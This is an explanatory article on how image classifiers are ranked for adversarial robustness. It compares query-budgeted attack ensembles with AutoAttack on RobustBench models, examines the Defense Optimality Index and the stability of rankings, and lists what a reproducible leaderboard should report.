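They recorded the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a user can stop early and continue later. The table shows how they divided the 12,000 queries.

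| Norm | Base runs | Restarts | Targeted runs | Attack with the most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 | σ-zero, 8,500 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 | APGDmin, 9,000 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 | PDGD, 6,100 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 | APGDmin, 7,500 |

DDN came first for ℓ2 in AttackBench but gets no queries in that norm, probably because the other attacks already find equally small perturbations on the same images.

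Targeted runs get no queries in the 4,000-query ensembles and almost none in ℓ∞ even with 12,000 queries. AutoAttack relies on targeted runs much more. Croce and Hein found that nine targeted runs of APGD beat five random restarts of the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models outside MNIST, though the targeted runs had 900 steps in total and the untargeted runs had 500.

The greedy algorithm may undervalue targeted runs because, unlike restarts, they have to follow an order. A run against the third most likely wrong class can't get more queries than the run against the second, which can't get more than the run against the first. If only the third run would help, the algorithm has to add two useless runs before it gains anything, and it doesn't evaluate that many steps ahead.

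### Results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues then tested the ensembles on the 13 held-out models. The next table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack. AutoAttack's optimality scores are based on linear interpolation between its results at ten perturbation budgets.

| Norm | AutoAttack's mean score | Ensemble's mean score | Ensemble's robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack's | Models on which the ensemble's robust accuracy was as low or lower |
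|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |

The ensemble is clearly stronger in ℓ2. Even with 4,000 queries, it matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 models. The average difference is 1.5 points, but about two thirds of that comes from three ImageNet models (I3, I9 and I10), with differences of 3.9 to 4.8 points. The other ten average 0.7 points. RobustBench has no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet, so these three differences don't affect its published order.

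In ℓ∞, AutoAttack is slightly stronger than the ensemble at the leaderboard's perturbation budget, even though it averaged at most 6,691 queries per image on the held-out models, compared with the ensemble's 12,000. The ensemble's advantage is that the same queries give the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget.

The differences in optimality score need more caution because they depend on straight lines drawn between the tested budgets. Suppose robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 40% at ε = 0.5 and 20% at ε = 1, and the drop happens just after 0.5. The true area under this part of the curve is about 0.10, but the straight line gives 0.15, so AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. If the drop happens just before 1, AutoAttack looks stronger than it is. This matters most in ℓ∞, where the scores differ by only 0.4 points. The ℓ2 result is safer because the direct comparison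 at the standard budget, which needs no interpolation, also favours the ensemble.

The ensembles scored almost as well on the held-out models as on the 17 used to build them; the gap was less than 0.4 points for every norm. However, nine of the 13 held-out models come from a paper or code library that also supplied one of the 17. The test therefore shows that the ensembles work on similar models, but it is weaker evidence that they would work on a new kind of defence.

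### An index without a chosen budget

To rank models by their whole curves, Scionis and colleagues introduce the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves under the ensemble. These distances form the defence frontier, a kind of ideal model that combines the best result for every image. The index is

index = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier's curve

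The area under a model's curve is the mean distance the ensemble finds, counting images the model misclassifies before any attack as zero. Ranking models by the index is therefore the same as ranking them by this mean.

The index can rank a model higher because of a large distance on a single image. Suppose model R has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0 on four images, while model S has 0.6 on all of them. The frontier takes the larger distance on each image, so its distances are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.2. R's mean is 0.825, which gives it an index of 69% of the frontier mean, while S's mean of 0.6 gives it 50%. R ranks higher, although at ε = 0.5 it is robust on one image and S on all four.

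The index removes the need to choose a budget but still involves a value judgement, because it gives equal weight to every part of the curve, including perturbations so large that the true label may no longer be clear. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is robust at small or large perturbations, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

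The index also depends on which models are in the pool. If another model had a distance of 5 on the fourth image, the frontier's mean would rise to 1.7, and the scores would fall to 49% for R and 35% for S. Their order wouldn't change, because both scores have the same denominator. Adding models can therefore change a model's score and rank, but it can't reorder the existing models.

Allowing more queries can change how models rank. In ℓ0, C15 was ahead of C8 with 4,000 queries (60.3 against 59.8) but behind with 12,000 (56.8 against 63.4). C8's index rose because its distances shrank less than those on the frontier. But in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same at all three query limits.

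### How much the order changes

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten different budgets. For ℓ2 perturbations, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models varied in rank by at least five places across these budgets. For ℓ∞ perturbations, all ten ImageNet models varied by at least two places.

These figures show that no single ranking holds at every budget, but they exaggerate the practical problem. At a budget close to zero, the ranking follows accuracy on clean images, which RobustBench already reports separately. Models also often have similar robust accuracy, so a small change can move one by several places. In ℓ2 at the standard budget, for example, the models in 7th to 14th place are all within six points of each other.

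The following table gives a more useful comparison, between the ranking of five models at the standard budget and their ranking by the index. Both rankings use the 12,000-query ensembles.

| Norm and dataset | Model | Norm used in training | Rank at the standard budget | Rank by the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | C8 | ℓ1 | 14 | 3 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 15 | 7 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | C19 | ℓ∞ | 5 | 8 |
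| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | C6 | ℓ∞ | 3 | 1 |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet | I3 | ℓ∞ | 1 | 4 |

In ℓ2, the choice of budget greatly affects the ranks of C8 and C9. But the four CIFAR-10 models trained only for ℓ2 keep the same order among themselves, except that C2 and C13 swap. Those two differ by only one image out of 1,000 at the standard budget. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, no model with a robust accuracy above zero moves by more than two places. The budget therefore seems to matter most when models trained for different norms are ranked together. RobustBench avoids this by testing each model under the norm it was trained for.

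A fair argument for curves is that an attacker isn't bound by the norm used in training. C6 ranks first by the index in ℓ∞ but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Its rank changes much more with the norm than with the budget. RobustBench has no ranking for ℓ0 or ℓ1.

In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models, I1 and I3, whose order reverses beyond the standard budget but not before it. Their tables suggest this is an undercount. At 4/255, I3 has higher robust accuracy than I4 (54.1% against 51.3%), but I4 has the larger area under its curve (79.5 against 75.0 on the index), so I4 must be more robust at some other budget.

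That budget is probably above 4/255. In the list by Croce and colleagues, both ImageNet models from I3's paper have higher clean accuracy than any of the six from I4's, so I3 almost certainly leads at ε = 0 as well. On CIFAR-10, C6 similarly trails C4 and C19 at 8/255 but beats both on the index.

### When a weaker curve justifies rejection

Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to compare a new model with an established one using less computation. The user runs the 12,000-query ensemble on the established model and only the 4,000-query ensemble on the new one. If the new model's curve is already lower at every perturbation budget, the user can reject it, because further queries can only lower its curve. In their ℓ∞ example, this rejects C9 in favor of C6 after a third of the queries.

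This argument holds only if the established model's curve stays fixed. Both curves are upper bounds on true robustness, so a better attack could lower the established model's curve too. Suppose the established model has an estimated robust accuracy of 60% and the new one 55%, but their true robust accuracies are 50% and 52%. The rule then rejects the more robust model. For C9 and C6, a reversal is unlikely because the gap at 8/255 is about 31 points, but the ranking would be much less reliable if the gap were small.

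Even a large gap can mislead if the established model masks its gradients. Every attack in the new ensembles' pool follows gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure them. The ensembles could therefore overestimate such a model's robustness as badly as AutoAttack overestimated that of Ensemble everything everywhere. The pool also lacks a check like AutoAttack's, which warns users when the gradient-free Square Attack finds errors that the gradient attacks missed. Adding a gradient-free attack to the pool would help with both problems.

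No independent test of the ensembles seems to have appeared by early October 2026. One would be useful because both groups evaluate models mainly with attacks they helped create. Pintor and Biggio helped create FMN and the new ensembles. Croce and Hein created APGD, FAB and AutoAttack, and also work on RobustBench.

### What a ranking should report

RobustBench's data files record each model's architecture, any extra training data, the budget, the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy claimed in the original paper and the AutoAttack result. To check a ranking fully, another researcher would also need the following:

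- **The exact model and image preparation.** Croce and colleagues note that even clean accuracy on ImageNet can vary slightly with software versions. When they corrected the image preparation for their separate ranking on naturally corrupted images, the top two ImageNet models swapped places.
- **The norm and the range of budgets.** A ranking by area should state where the area ends and include the curves, so that readers can see where models cross. A ranking at one budget should explain why that budget matters.
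- **The attacks as they were run.** This includes the code version, loss, number of steps, restarts, target classes and random seeds, along with the average number of queries per image and what counts as a query.
- **The result for every image.** With the distances, or the adversarial images themselves, anyone can redraw the curve, confirm that each perturbation is valid, and combine the results with those of a new attack.
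- **The uncertainty in the order.** At 8/255, C4 leads C19 by 67.9% to 67.8% on 1,000 images, which is a difference of one image. Results for the same images on both models show how often each one succeeds where the other fails.
- **Any stronger result from elsewhere.** The ranking should give the standard figure and the best known figure separately, as RobustBench does, and name the attack responsible for any difference.
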